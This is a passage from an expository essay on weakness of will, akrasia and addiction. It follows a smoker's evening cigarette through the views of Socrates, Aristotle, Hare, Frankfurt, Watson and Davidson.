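# Weakness of will, compulsion and addiction: when people act against what they value

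## Acting against what one values: the cases and the terms

Weakness of will is the everyday name for a common failing, such as staying on the couch while thinking it is time to get up and start work, or having a third drink while thinking that two were enough. Philosophers have argued about such behaviour since Plato's Socrates, who denied that anyone ever does one thing while believing that another available course would be better. Psychologists, economists and clinicians who treat addiction study much the same behaviour, often under other names.

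The Greek word for weakness of will is *akrasia*, literally a lack of mastery. Latin writers translated it as *incontinentia*, which is why older English translations use "incontinence". According to Tappolet (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*, most philosophers now accept that weakness of will, which Socrates thought impossible, is a common experience, and they treat it as a failure of practical rationality in general, whereas earlier writers saw it as a moral failing. Addiction and compulsion belong to the same subject because people with addictions also seem, at least some of the time, to act against what they care about. Whether addiction is a stronger form of the ordinary failing or something different is disputed.

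### A cigarette at nine in the evening

A man who has smoked for twenty years says he wants to stop. He wants this for himself, not to please his wife or his doctor, and he would be glad if someone could remove the habit overnight. One evening after dinner, he goes out on the balcony and lights a cigarette. Nobody has pressed him, and he knows it is a cigarette. Any of the following may be true of him.

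- He does not really judge that stopping is best. He wants to stop, much as people sincerely want to learn Italian, but when he takes everything together he ranks the cigarettes higher.
- He judges, at nine o'clock, that it would be best not to smoke, and he smokes anyway.
- He resolved last Sunday to stop, and he has now changed his mind.
- He preferred stopping this morning and prefers smoking now, with the packet in reach. Tomorrow morning he may well prefer stopping again.
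- He cannot help it.
- He has a reason to smoke that his stated judgment leaves out. Perhaps the cigarette gives him his only ten minutes alone in the day, and he has never counted that when working out what would be best.

Several of these can be true at once. For instance, a craving might change what he prefers, and the new preference might then lead him to drop his resolution.

Tappolet, in *Self-control and Akrasia*, similarly considers how two cases might be redescribed. In one, Ulysses has failed to get himself tied to the mast and jumps overboard to join the Sirens. In the other, a woman named Sarah takes a third chocolate mousse. One suggestion is that Sarah may judge only that she should eat less overall, a goal so vague that it is compatible with eating any particular dessert. "I want to stop" can be vague in the same way, since no single cigarette keeps a man a smoker. Tappolet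 grants that each redescription fits some possible version of the case, but adds that it may still be false of the person in question. The plain description, that she judged she should not and freely did, is not obviously contradictory, so the burden of proof is on those who think it can never be true.

### Desire, judgment, intention, resolution

Philosophers use *desire* very broadly and usually treat *want* as a synonym. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observed that we learn little from hearing that someone wants to do something, since he may feel nothing at the prospect, may not know that he wants it, or may want something else far more. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, likewise counts as a want virtually anything that can help explain why someone acted intentionally. In this usage, a smoker can want to smoke and want not to smoke at the same time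 without contradiction.

The broad usage can lead to empty explanations, however. If a person's strongest desire is by definition the one he acts on, then saying that the smoker acted on his strongest desire is true but explains nothing. Watson saw this and pointed out that "what he most wants" can mean either the object of his strongest desire or the thing he values most. The smoker at nine may feel a stronger desire for the cigarette but value being rid of the habit more.

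A *better judgment* is a person's own verdict, at the time of acting, on which of his options is best overall. It can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a diner who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal while judging the cereal to be healthier. His choice is not puzzling, because health is only one consideration and he thinks taste outweighs it here. It would be puzzling if he judged the cereal better all things considered and still took the mousse. Similarly, a smoker may think that cigarettes damage his lungs or cost too much without judging that stopping is best overall. He makes that judgment only if he weighs those points against the pleasure and calm of smoking and concludes that he should stop.

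The smoker also has to be making the judgment at the time. Tappolet notes that it is natural to think of a judgment as something that occurs, whereas a person can hold a belief without thinking about it. At nine o'clock the smoker may believe that he should stop, in the sense that he would say so if asked, without the thought crossing his mind.

A person who has an *intention* has settled on what he is going to do. A better judgment does not settle this by itself, since someone can think for years that he ought to stop without ever setting a date to do it. Frankfurt remarked that even a person with a settled intention may do something else because a conflicting desire proves stronger.

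A *resolution* is an intention that someone forms to withstand desires he expects to feel later. When the smoker decides on Sunday not to smoke on Monday, he forms a resolution rather than an ordinary plan, because he knows he will want a cigarette after dinner and would rather not reconsider then. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that weakness of will is giving up such a resolution when one should have kept it.

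*Akrasia*, as philosophers now define it, is acting freely and intentionally against one's present better judgment. Each qualification excludes a similar case. Ulysses has not jumped into the sea intentionally if he trips over a loose rope and falls in, or if he is so confused that he thinks jumping is the way to escape the Sirens. He has not jumped freely if a gust of wind pushes him or a compulsive urge drives him. A better judgment can be wrong, so a person may do the right thing by acting against it, which philosophers call *inverse akrasia*.

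*Compulsion* is action driven by a motive that the person could not resist. Some writers require only that the person could not resist it reliably. The difference matters for a smoker who resists cigarettes on most evenings but gives in on one.

Many philosophers treat "weakness of will" and "akrasia" as two names for one thing, but Holton does not. Ordinary speech is unlikely to settle the matter. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May examined earlier studies of how people use the phrase and ran their own experiments. They tentatively concluded that the everyday notion is a prototype or cluster concept, with various factors affecting whether people apply it, and that neither of the definitions then on offer was quite right. It is therefore best to use "weakness of will" for the everyday failing, leaving its analysis open, and "akrasia" for the narrower notion.

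### Conflict at one moment and conflict between moments

Suppose the smoker told a friend at eight in the morning that it would be best to stop, then lit a cigarette at nine that night. Smoking conflicted with what he had said, but whether he was in conflict with himself as he lit the cigarette depends on what he judged best at that moment. If he still thought he should not smoke, he acted against his own current judgment. If he had come to think that one more would do no harm, he acted as he then judged best, and the conflict was only with his judgment that morning.

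An act is akratic only if it conflicts with the person's better judgment at the time of acting. If it conflicts only with an earlier judgment, the person has merely changed their mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Breaking a resolution, by contrast, always takes time, because the person must form the resolution before giving it up. A person can fail in both ways at once by breaking a resolution while still judging that they ought to keep it.

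Some changes of mind are suspicious, however. Watson described desires that "colour" a person's evaluations, so that he is inclined to call the thing good only while he feels the desire. In a cool moment he is likely to regret having been influenced in this way and to think that he should guard against it. A *judgment shift* occurs when temptation changes what a person judges best. Watson distinguished this from the innocent judgment that something is worth doing when one has a certain desire. A man may think it worthwhile to eat when he is hungry, and he will think so just as firmly after lunch. In the same way, a smoker might always hold that a cigarette is worth having when the craving is bad. His judgment has not shifted, because it always included that condition.

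In a similar pattern, called *preference reversal*, a person prefers a larger, later reward while both rewards are some way off, but switches to the smaller, sooner one when it is close. The term does not require the person to have judged what is best, so it can apply to a smoker who has never deliberated about smoking.

It is hard to tell these cases apart from outside. An akratic smoker and a smoker whose judgment has shifted may tell their friends the same thing beforehand, light up at the same time and feel the same regret afterwards. They differ in what they think as they light up, and asking them at that moment might well change what they think. The philosophical puzzle depends on this difference, because the dispute is over whether anyone freely and intentionally acts against a judgment they still hold. As Tappolet observes, nobody doubts that people abandon resolutions unreasonably,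 have irrational changes of desire or fail to control desires they would like to control.

### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Frankfurt compared two men whose addictions to narcotics had the same physiological cause. To describe how the men differed, he distinguished desires by their objects. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire.

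A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, although he has no wish to take it and may sensibly make sure that he cannot. Frankfurt used the word *will* for the desire that moves a person, or would move him, all the way to action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*.

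One of the two men hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but the craving is always too strong. Frankfurt thought that this unwilling addict could meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Both desires are literally his, but he has sided with the desire to refrain and withdrawn from the desire for the drug. Frankfurt called the other man a *wanton*, meaning someone who does not care which of his desires moves him. The wanton may deliberate cleverly about how to obtain the drug. He may even have some desire to refrain, perhaps through conditioning, and so hesitate before taking it. An observer who saw only the hesitation could easily mistake him for the unwilling addict.

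Frankfurt stipulated that both men inevitably succumb. The smoker's case includes no such stipulation, so "he cannot help it" is only one of several possibilities. Whether many real people resemble the unwilling addict is an empirical question. Heyman (2017) reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years, which is a reason for caution. Heyman proposes that people who do not want to desire drugs, and who manage to stop craving them, pass Frankfurt's own test for free will. This does not refute Frankfurt's example, since a man may be helpless tonight and recover five years from now. But the example is a philosopher's construction and should not be taken as a description of addiction.

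The two cases may also differ in what the person objects to. The unwilling addict objects to being moved by his desire. The smoker may object only to the prospect of lung cancer, not to the desire itself, and might happily go on satisfying it if cigarettes were harmless.

### What a person values

A person values what matters to him from his own point of view, not everything he happens to desire. Watson gave the example of a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing to be said for doing it, not even a small attraction that other considerations outweigh. Such cases are probably rare. More often a person values what he desires, but the desire is out of proportion to the value he places on it, as with a smoker who enjoys tobacco but ranks his health above it.

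Theories differ on what makes something a person's value. Watson defined a person's values by judgment, as the ends and principles that the person would set out, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. He admitted that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with such a worked-out conception. He also thought behaviour mattered, since if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being his value.

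Watson also did not think that every "I should" expresses a value. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still feel aversion and guilt about it after he has stopped seeing any justification for those feelings. A smoker's guilt could persist in the same way.

Frankfurt's second-order volitions might instead show what a person values. Watson objected that they are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special standing. A man could be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires prevails as the wanton is to which of his cravings does. Frankfurt had foreseen that this could lead to an endless regress of higher-order desires, and had answered that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that a desire gets its special standing from the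 commitment rather than from its order. The objection has some force, particularly since Frankfurt allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

Resolutions are another candidate, since a person's commitments over time may represent him better than his judgment at any one moment. Other philosophers consider a wider set of concerns, including feelings and attachments that the person would never mention if asked what he values. Nomy Arpaly, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a person's best judgment is "just another belief". On this view, the ten minutes alone on the balcony may matter a good deal to the smoker even though he never mentions them when he describes himself.

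The cigarette at nine raises the questions of what went wrong, if anything did, and what smoking it shows about the smoker's values. An answer to one question narrows the possible answers to the other but does not settle it. If he could not resist, the act is poor evidence of what he values, but that does not make his stated judgment good evidence. If he had a reason that he has never put into words, the act may be better evidence than anything he says.

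Some philosophers doubt that observers know enough to say whether an addict values satisfying the addictive desire more than other things. According to Stephen Kershnar's commentary, Savulescu and Foddy's *A Liberal Account of Addiction* asserts that, for all anyone can tell, an addict may value satisfying that desire most. This claim is about the limits of what we know, so it is compatible with a particular addict valuing many things more.

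## Socrates, Aristotle and Hare on whether anyone knowingly does worse

Socrates would tell the smoker on the balcony that he has misdescribed himself. If he is free to leave the cigarette alone but lights it, he does not at that moment think it better to leave it alone. The argument for this comes near the end of Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Protagoras was a famous sophist, a professional teacher who offered, for a fee, to make young men successful in private and public life.

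### "Overcome by pleasure"

Socrates asks Protagoras whether he agrees with most people that knowledge does not govern what anyone does. They think that a man can know what is best, and be able to do it, while passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave. When he then does something worse, they say it is because he was "overcome by pleasure". Protagoras disagrees with them, and adds that it would be a disgrace for him above all men to rank anything higher than wisdom and knowledge. This is unlikely to convince the public, so Socrates questions an imaginary crowd, with Protagoras answering on its behalf.

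Socrates first asks why people call some pleasures bad. Food, drink and sex are pleasant at the time, but people call overindulgence in them bad because it later brings disease and poverty. The crowd agrees that disease and poverty are bad only because they cause pain and take away other pleasures. Likewise, people call physical training, military service and cautery good, although they hurt, because they lead to health, safe cities and wealth, which bring pleasure and relief from pain. Socrates challenges the crowd to name any other end that makes things good or bad. They cannot, so they are committed to the view that pleasure is the good and pain the bad, which philosophers call *ethical hedonism*. He offers them the chance to withdraw this view before he continues.

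If "pleasure" and "the good" name the same thing, either can stand in for the other. The popular claim that a man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because he is overcome by pleasure then becomes the claim that he does it, knowing that it is bad, because he is overcome by the good. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good in the act was worth the bad that came with it. The crowd has to say no, because otherwise the man made no mistake. But the good can fail to be worth the bad only by being smaller or fewer. "Being overcome" therefore means taking a greater amount of bad in exchange for a smaller amount of good. Socrates then makes the opposite substitution, replacing "good" and "bad" with "pleasant" and "painful", so that the man knowingly takes more pain for less pleasure.

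Socrates rejects the objection that pleasure now is very different from pleasure or pain later. He replies that they differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain. On his view, someone practised at weighing pleasures and pains counts the near and the distant alike and chooses the more pleasant course.

Socrates agrees that something goes wrong when people overindulge, and he explains it as an error of measurement. Objects look larger and sounds seem louder from nearby than from far away. In the same way, an immediate pleasure seems greater than it is and a distant pain seems smaller. Psychologists now describe this effect with discount curves, which plot how the value of a reward falls with delay. Socrates argues that if our welfare depended on choosing large objects, an art of measurement would save us by showing us their true sizes. Since our welfare depends on choosing the greater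 pleasure, we need an art of measuring pleasures and pains. He says that what the crowd calls being overcome by pleasure is the lack of this art, which he describes as ignorance in the highest degree. He adds, surely with some irony, that Protagoras and his fellow sophists Prodicus and Hippias claim to cure this ignorance, and that people do badly because they will not pay for lessons.

Plato has all three sophists agree that this is absolutely true. They also accept that nobody who knows, or even thinks, that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one, and that nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad. Both conclusions go well beyond the crowd's original remark.

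### What the argument needs from hedonism

It is not clear what makes the claim absurd after the substitution. Taking more bad for less good is foolish, but people do foolish things, and this may be what the crowd had in mind. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, reviews several proposals. Gerasimos Santas thought the claim contradicts psychological hedonism, the view that people always seek the most pleasure they can get. Gregory Vlastos thought it absurd because nobody could knowingly choose the smaller of two goods. Wolfsdorf objects that Socrates has not yet introduced any such principle when he comments on the first substitution. The crowd has agreed only that pleasure is what makes things good, which leaves open whether people always pursue it. When Socrates says which side of the scales is "to be taken", the Greek could mean that a person should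 take it or that he cannot help taking it. Wolfsdorf prefers "should", because nothing earlier in the conversation would lead a listener to expect the other meaning.

Wolfsdorf himself proposes that the popular claim contradicts itself. If the good in the act overcame the bad, the act must have contained more good than bad. But the crowd also calls the act a mistake, so it must have contained more bad than good. The argument works only if "overcome" means "outweigh in value". The crowd could answer that the pleasure had the stronger pull although it was worth less. This answer requires only Watson's distinction between what a person desires most strongly and what he values most. So even if Socrates has shown that "overcome by pleasure" is a poor explanation, he has not shown that the behaviour it was supposed to explain never happens.

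In *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good* (2021), Pasnau argues that hedonism matters to Socrates' argument because it makes all goods the same in kind. He imagines a nurse who offers a blood donor a choice of two equally effective needles, one almost painless and the other painful. Because the needles differ only in how much they hurt, nobody could intelligibly choose the painful one without some bizarre background story. Socrates' argument requires the options in every choice to differ only in amount, as these do.

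Pasnau adds that a person who can compare all goods on one scale may still be tempted by a lesser good. Someone might be able to put a price on everything she buys, and know that another pair of shoes is worth less than the other things she could buy with the money, yet still find shoes irresistible. They can tempt her because they appeal to her in their own way. If she saw the shoes and the alternatives merely as smaller and larger amounts of the same thing, the shoes would have no special appeal.

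On this reading, the argument does not need pleasure, since any single, uniform value would serve equally well. But the person choosing has to see his options in terms of that value. The truth of hedonism would not be enough if he did not believe it, and Pasnau thinks that even believing it in theory would not be enough, because appearances might still mislead him when he chooses. The smoker does not see ten quiet minutes on the balcony and a lower risk of cancer at sixty as smaller and larger amounts of the same thing, so the argument does not show that he cannot knowingly choose the cigarette.

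Pasnau accepts this limit and thinks Plato did too. He takes the remark that giving in to oneself is "nothing but ignorance" to explain why akrasia happens, not to deny that it does. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the conclusion, which covers anyone who even thinks another course is better. Wolfsdorf takes that wording literally. On his reading, Socrates holds that people's beliefs about what is best always govern what they do, whether those beliefs are true or false. If Wolfsdorf is right about the meaning, Socrates claimed more than his argument supports.

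Scholars also disagree about whether Socrates accepts hedonism. He introduces it by questioning the crowd, and Protagoras at first resists it, saying that it is good to live pleasantly only if one enjoys honourable things. Pasnau points out that Socrates seems to reject hedonism sharply in other dialogues, including the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*. Terence Irwin, Justin Gosling and C. C. W. Taylor nevertheless argue that Socrates is serious about hedonism in the *Protagoras*. Wolfsdorf reports that most commentators now disagree with them. He sees a joke at the expense of the sophists, who are so pleased to hear that people need their lessons that they endorse the opinion of the masses they look down on.

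Storey (2018), in *Sex, Wealth, & Courage*, argues instead that Socrates defends a kind of hedonism, but one that counts virtuous actions as pleasant in their own right, even though they don't look pleasant. On Storey's reading, the crowd values health, wealth and power as useful for almost any life without asking what they are useful for. It is committed to hedonism only in the sense that, if it did ask, pleasure is the only answer it could give. Storey thinks this also explains why people give in to temptation. Everyone can see what is good about cake, but few people have a firm grasp of why they want to be healthy, so their commitment to health wavers when cake is in front of them. This explanation doesn't depend on hedonism being true. A smoker who has never worked out what he wants extra years of life for is probably easier to tempt than one who has.

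### Does measuring cure the illusion?

According to Storey, the error Socrates describes has three stages. A person starts with the true belief that it is better not to do something. When he gets the opportunity, the nearness of the pleasure makes it look greater, and he comes to believe that it is better to do it. Soon afterwards the appearance fades, his first belief returns, and he regrets what he did. This is a judgment shift, and Storey acknowledges that it seems to leave out the conflict people feel while giving in. A common reply is that the person's beliefs alternate quickly, from "I shouldn't" to "I will" and back again, so he never holds both views at once.

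Some evenings on the balcony probably go like this, but whether all of them do depends on how far the comparison with eyesight holds. When someone measures two lines and finds them equal, one may go on looking longer, but he no longer believes that it is. Storey stresses that such an appearance is not a belief, and that measurement takes away its authority without necessarily making it vanish. So the smoker might know perfectly well that cigarettes look better to him after dinner than they are, correct for this, conclude that he should not smoke, and still feel drawn to the one in his hand. Socrates must say either that the smoker will now put it down or that he has not mastered the art of measurement. If the only sign of mastery is never giving in, no counterexample can refute the second answer, but it also no longer explains why people give in.

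### Aristotle on having knowledge and using it

Aristotle thought that Socrates's denial that anyone knowingly does worse plainly conflicts with experience, but in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Standard Ebooks edition) he ends up granting Socrates a good deal. His method is to collect the common opinions on a subject, raise difficulties for them, and keep as many as he can. One common opinion is that an incontinent person knows that his act is bad and does it because of passion, so Aristotle asks in what sense such a person knows this.

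Aristotle first rejects the compromise view that the incontinent person acts against a mere opinion about what is best, not against knowledge. If the opinion were weak, we would forgive him for abandoning it in the face of strong desire, but we blame him. If the opinion is firm, acting against it is as hard to explain as acting against knowledge, since some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

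Aristotle's own solution begins by distinguishing two senses of "know", one for a person who has knowledge but isn't using it and another for a person who has it in mind and is using it. It would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he is using, but not so strange if he merely has it. He might also use only part of what he knows. For example, he could have clearly in mind that dry food is good for people and that he is a person, without noticing that the food in front of him is dry.

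Passion can also keep a man from using what he knows. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk has his knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another, because he cannot call on it. Aristotle says that anger and sexual desire also alter the body and sometimes drive people mad, so the incontinent man has his knowledge in much the same way as the drunk. He may still say "I shouldn't be doing this", but that is little evidence that he can use his knowledge. People in such states can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners string together the words of a science before they understand them. The incontinent man may also be reciting words, as an actor does on stage.

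Aristotle then uses his account of practical reasoning to explain how the act comes about. A person combines a general judgment with a particular one from perception. If the reasoning is theoretical, he must accept the conclusion that follows, and if it is practical, he must act on it straight away, provided that he can and nothing prevents him. For example, if he judges that everything sweet should be tasted and that this thing is sweet, he tastes it.

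In Aristotle's account, the incontinent person has two general judgments, one against tasting and another that everything sweet is pleasant. He perceives that this thing is sweet, and he has an appetite for it. The perception combines with the second judgment, and appetite, which can move the body, leads him to taste. He has reasoned in a way, and it is his desire, not his beliefs about sweetness, that conflicts with the judgment against tasting. Aristotle infers that animals cannot be incontinent, since they have no general judgments, only images and memories of particular things.

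The smoker's evening fits this fairly well. He has a general judgment that he should not smoke, and another that a cigarette after dinner is relaxing. When he sees the packet, he connects it with the thought about relaxing rather than with the rule. Aristotle says little about where the connection with the rule fails, only that a man under the influence of passion either lacks the particular premise or has it only as a drunk has the verses he recites. Aristotle therefore agrees with Socrates that passion does not drag about knowledge in the strict sense. It affects only the person's perceptual grasp of the thing in front of him. Aristotle leaves it to natural scientists to explain how the person recovers his knowledge afterwards, as with sleepers and drunks.

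### Incontinence, self-indulgence and disease

Aristotle limits incontinence in the strict sense to the bodily pleasures of touch and taste. People who go too far in pursuing honour or money, or in anger, against their own better reason, are incontinent only by analogy. He is easier on anger than on appetite because, he says, anger listens to reason but mishears it, like a servant who runs off before hearing the whole instruction.

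Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of incontinent people. *Weak* people deliberate and reach a conclusion, but fail to keep to it because of passion. *Impetuous* people, called "hasty" in older translations, do not deliberate, because their impressions come too fast or too strongly. Some people can resist better when forewarned, he says, just as people are harder to tickle when they expect it.

Both kinds differ from the *self-indulgent* person (older translations have "profligate"), who chooses excessive pleasures because he believes one should always pursue the pleasure at hand. The incontinent person doesn't believe this but pursues the pleasure anyway, so their behavior may look the same. Aristotle compares the incontinent person to a city that has good laws but never applies them, and the self-indulgent person to a city that applies bad laws.

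Aristotle thinks the incontinent person is easier to help than the self-indulgent person, who feels no remorse and is wrong about the ends of life, which people learn through nature and training rather than argument. In the incontinent person, the best part survives. Aristotle compares self-indulgence to a chronic disease such as consumption, and incontinence to epilepsy, which comes and goes. He mentions the objection that a good argument could change the self-indulgent person's mind, while the incontinent person already has the right opinion and acts against it. A proverb he cites with this objection asks what you can drink to wash it down if you are choking on water. Aristotle's view here is very different from that of Socrates, who would have to teach both men the same art of measurement.

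Aristotle also excludes some behaviour from incontinence in the strict sense. He attributes nail-biting, hair-pulling and eating earth to disease or habit, and he excludes people who have brought themselves into a diseased condition by habitual indulgence. He would pardon a man who gives in to an exceptionally violent pleasure or pain after a struggle. He is surprised when someone cannot hold out against things that most people resist, unless heredity or disease is the cause.

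Aristotle also considers inverse akrasia. In Sophocles's play *Philoctetes*, Ulysses persuades the young Neoptolemus to deceive a sick man, but Neoptolemus abandons the plan because he hates lying. If incontinence meant abandoning any resolution, this would be a praiseworthy case of it. The sophists could then argue that foolishness combined with incontinence is virtue, since a man who always did the opposite of what he wrongly thought best would do well. Aristotle replies that incontinence in the strict sense means abandoning a right purpose, and only incidentally means abandoning any purpose at all. He adds that Neoptolemus acted for a noble pleasure. Modern definitions of akrasia include such cases.

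### Clouded or clear-eyed?

By the modern definition, an akratic person still holds his better judgment while acting against it. Interpreters disagree about whether Aristotle allowed for this clear-eyed kind of akrasia or only for a clouded kind, in which passion keeps the person from using that judgment.

Aristotle's comparison of the incontinent man to sleepers and drunks supports the clouded reading, as does his remark that Socrates turned out to be right. He repeats the comparison near the end of his discussion, where he says that the incontinent man does not know in the way that someone using his knowledge does. Other passages count against this reading. Aristotle says that the weak deliberate and then fail to abide by the result. He thinks that people who keep their reason and disobey it, since they give in to a slighter impulse, are worse than people who momentarily lose their reason.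 He also says that the incontinent man, unlike the vicious man, knows what his acts are like.

One way to reconcile these passages is that the weak person's judgment may be clear while he deliberates but clouded by the time he acts. This fits the statement that he does not abide by his conclusions, but it is harder to see how someone whose judgment is clouded keeps his reason and disobeys it. Another option is to apply the comparison with drunkenness only to impetuous people, but when Aristotle repeats it, he speaks of the incontinent man in general, and a few lines later he mentions both the weak and the impetuous. A third possibility is that the incontinent person sincerely thinks "I should not" but has not fully taken it in, like a beginner who can repeat the words of a science he has not yet absorbed. He would then lack knowledge in Aristotle's demanding sense but could still be akratic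 in the modern sense, which requires a judgment but not knowledge.

The clouded reading better fits Aristotle's explanation of how incontinence happens. The passages that suggest clear-eyed akrasia come where he is comparing types of character and deciding which are worse, and he does not explain there how anyone could act against knowledge that he was using. Still, they suggest that he recognised that such people exist, even though his explanation leaves little room for them.

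### Hare on what "ought" means

The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached a conclusion like Socrates' without relying on hedonism or a theory of how passion affects the mind. He argued from the meaning of words such as "ought", chiefly in *The Language of Morals* (1952). His view, *prescriptivism*, is that we use such words to prescribe conduct, not merely to describe things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument as follows.

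1. The function of a value judgment, such as "I ought to get up", is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command addressed to oneself does, such as "Let me get up."
4. So "I ought to get up" entails "Let me get up."
5. Whoever assents to a judgment must also assent to what it entails, or he has not really assented to it.
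6. Sincerely assenting to a command addressed to oneself means carrying it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.
7. So a person who could get up now and does not get up does not really judge that he ought to.

Hare held that a person who is able to do what he thinks he ought to do always does it, and that this follows from the meaning of the words. His claim is stronger than the claim that actions are good evidence of what people think they ought to do. Economists who infer preferences from choices may accept that this evidence can mislead.

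That leaves two ways to explain someone who appears to act against his judgment. He may have been unable to do otherwise. Hare's example was Medea, who kills her own children in Greek myth. He regarded her as helpless against her emotions. Or the person may be using "ought" in what Hare called an *inverted-commas* sense, to mean that other people, or the people whose opinions usually count, would say that he ought. A smoker who says "I know I ought to stop" could mean only that his doctor would tell him to. He would then be reporting somebody else's value judgment without making one himself.

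People of both kinds certainly exist, but they may not account for everyone who seems akratic. In 1956, J. L. Austin described a dinner at High Table, where the fellows of an Oxford or Cambridge college eat. Dessert is an ice-cream bombe, divided into one segment per person. Austin, who is very fond of ice cream, is tempted to take two segments and does. He does not snatch them or wolf them down while his colleagues look on in dismay. He wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

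Hare's first explanation, that the person could not resist, looks implausible in Austin's example. Austin helps himself calmly and shows no sign that he could not have stopped at one segment. His calm does not prove that he could have, since people may sometimes act calmly on an irresistible desire. But Hare would need some reason to think Austin was helpless other than the fact that he took the ice cream. The example is also awkward for the reading of Aristotle on which the person's knowledge is clouded, because Austin does not resemble someone who is drunk or mad. Socrates's explanation might fit better, since Austin could have overestimated how much he would enjoy the second segment, although nothing in the story suggests that he did.

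Hare can still use his second explanation, because Austin said only that he was conceivably going against his principles, which leaves open what he judged best. Perhaps Austin thought the rule of one segment each was a mere convention and a second helping was worth the small offence. For the case to be akrasia, he must himself have thought, as he reached for the spoon, that it would be better to leave the second segment for whoever had not yet had one. This is easy to imagine, but Hare must say that it is impossible and that anyone who believes it of himself is wrong about what he thinks.

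But Hare's classification does not depend on anything we could find out about the person. Suppose two men each take a second segment. One thinks the rule silly and mentions it only to amuse his neighbours. The other has thought about it, would defend it if challenged, tries to teach it to his children, and is ashamed as he eats. If both could have stopped at one, Hare has to say that neither judged that he ought to. We could agree to use "judge" in his way, but we would then need another word for what the second man has and the first lacks, and we would face the same question about whether someone can freely act against it.

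### The roundest stone

Hare argued that if a person can freely do one thing while judging another better, then value judgments have no special bearing on action and are like any other belief, which he found unacceptable. Someone may think a certain stone is the roundest nearby and pick up a different one. This isn't odd, since he may have no interest in round stones. Without a link between judging and acting, it would be no odder for someone to think one course of action the best open to him and choose the worst.

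This reply has force because people do find the second case odd, as they would the diner who took the mousse while judging the cereal better all things considered. Michael Bratman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not accept Hare's conclusion but made a related point about deliberation. People very often decide what to do by working out what would be best. If judgments about what is best were no more closely tied to action than other beliefs, working this out would be like working out what would be chic to do, and would matter only to people who happened to care about it.

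Hare is right, then, that there is some link between judging and acting. But he needs a link that never fails. He gets it in the second step of his argument, where he takes "guides conduct" to mean "entails an answer to the question what to do", and in the sixth, where assenting to that answer amounts to acting on it. People guide their conduct by many things that they sometimes fail to follow. A driver guided by a map will sometimes miss a turning even with the map open beside her, but she is still guided by the map and not by the novel on the back seat. If a better judgment normally leads to action, that is enough to explain why the smoker's cigarette is puzzling and picking up the second-roundest stone is not. It does not follow that the smoker was helpless or that he never meant what he said.

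## Davidson and Mele on free action against one's better judgment

Hare was right that judging an act best is linked to doing it, but his account ruled out freely doing something else. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), which most later philosophers of akrasia respond to, Donald Davidson tried to keep the link while allowing for such acts. He thought it certain that people sometimes act against a clear and steady better judgment with no hint of compulsion, although he granted that nobody could prove it. But he also accepted two principles that seem to make such acts impossible.

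### Davidson's definition

Davidson defined an act as *incontinent* if and only if the person does it intentionally, believes an alternative is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

The smoker on the balcony can act incontinently in a single lapse, even if his character is generally strong. He may also be wrong to believe he could leave the cigarette in the packet. Davidson held that a person can act freely even if the better alternative was not available, provided he believed it was. This matters for addiction because people can be wrong about what they can resist.

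To act incontinently, a person must also act intentionally under the right description. Davidson imagined a man who thinks it would be wrong to send a valentine to Marjorie Morningstar. He sends one to Marjorie Eveningstar, not knowing that she is the same woman. He has done something he thinks is wrong, but he did not intentionally send a valentine to Morningstar, so he has not acted incontinently.

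Davidson also wanted to separate the problem from the familiar picture of pleasure defeating duty, so he described a man who acts against his better judgment by doing the dutiful thing. The man has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up may spoil his night's sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong for him, and he wearily gets up and does it.

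### Two principles and an apparent contradiction

Davidson's first principle connects wanting with doing, and his second connects judging with wanting.

- P1: If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes himself free to do either, he will intentionally do the first if he does either of them intentionally.
- P2: If a person judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, he wants to do the first more than the second.

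Suppose the smoker judges it better to leave the cigarette than to smoke it. By P2, he wants to leave it more than he wants to smoke it. Since he believes he is free to do either, P1 implies that if he intentionally does one or the other, he will leave it. But he intentionally smokes it, so apparently he never made the judgment. The same reasoning applies to anyone, so it seems that nobody ever acts incontinently.

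One way out is to use Watson's distinction and say that "wants" refers to the strength of a desire in P1 and to what the person values in P2. The two principles produce a contradiction only if "wants" has the same sense in both. Davidson replied that the problem will return if some word can convincingly replace "wants" in both principles. This is true, but he did not show that such a word exists. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that we should reject P2, and that Davidson's solution only rephrases the problem.

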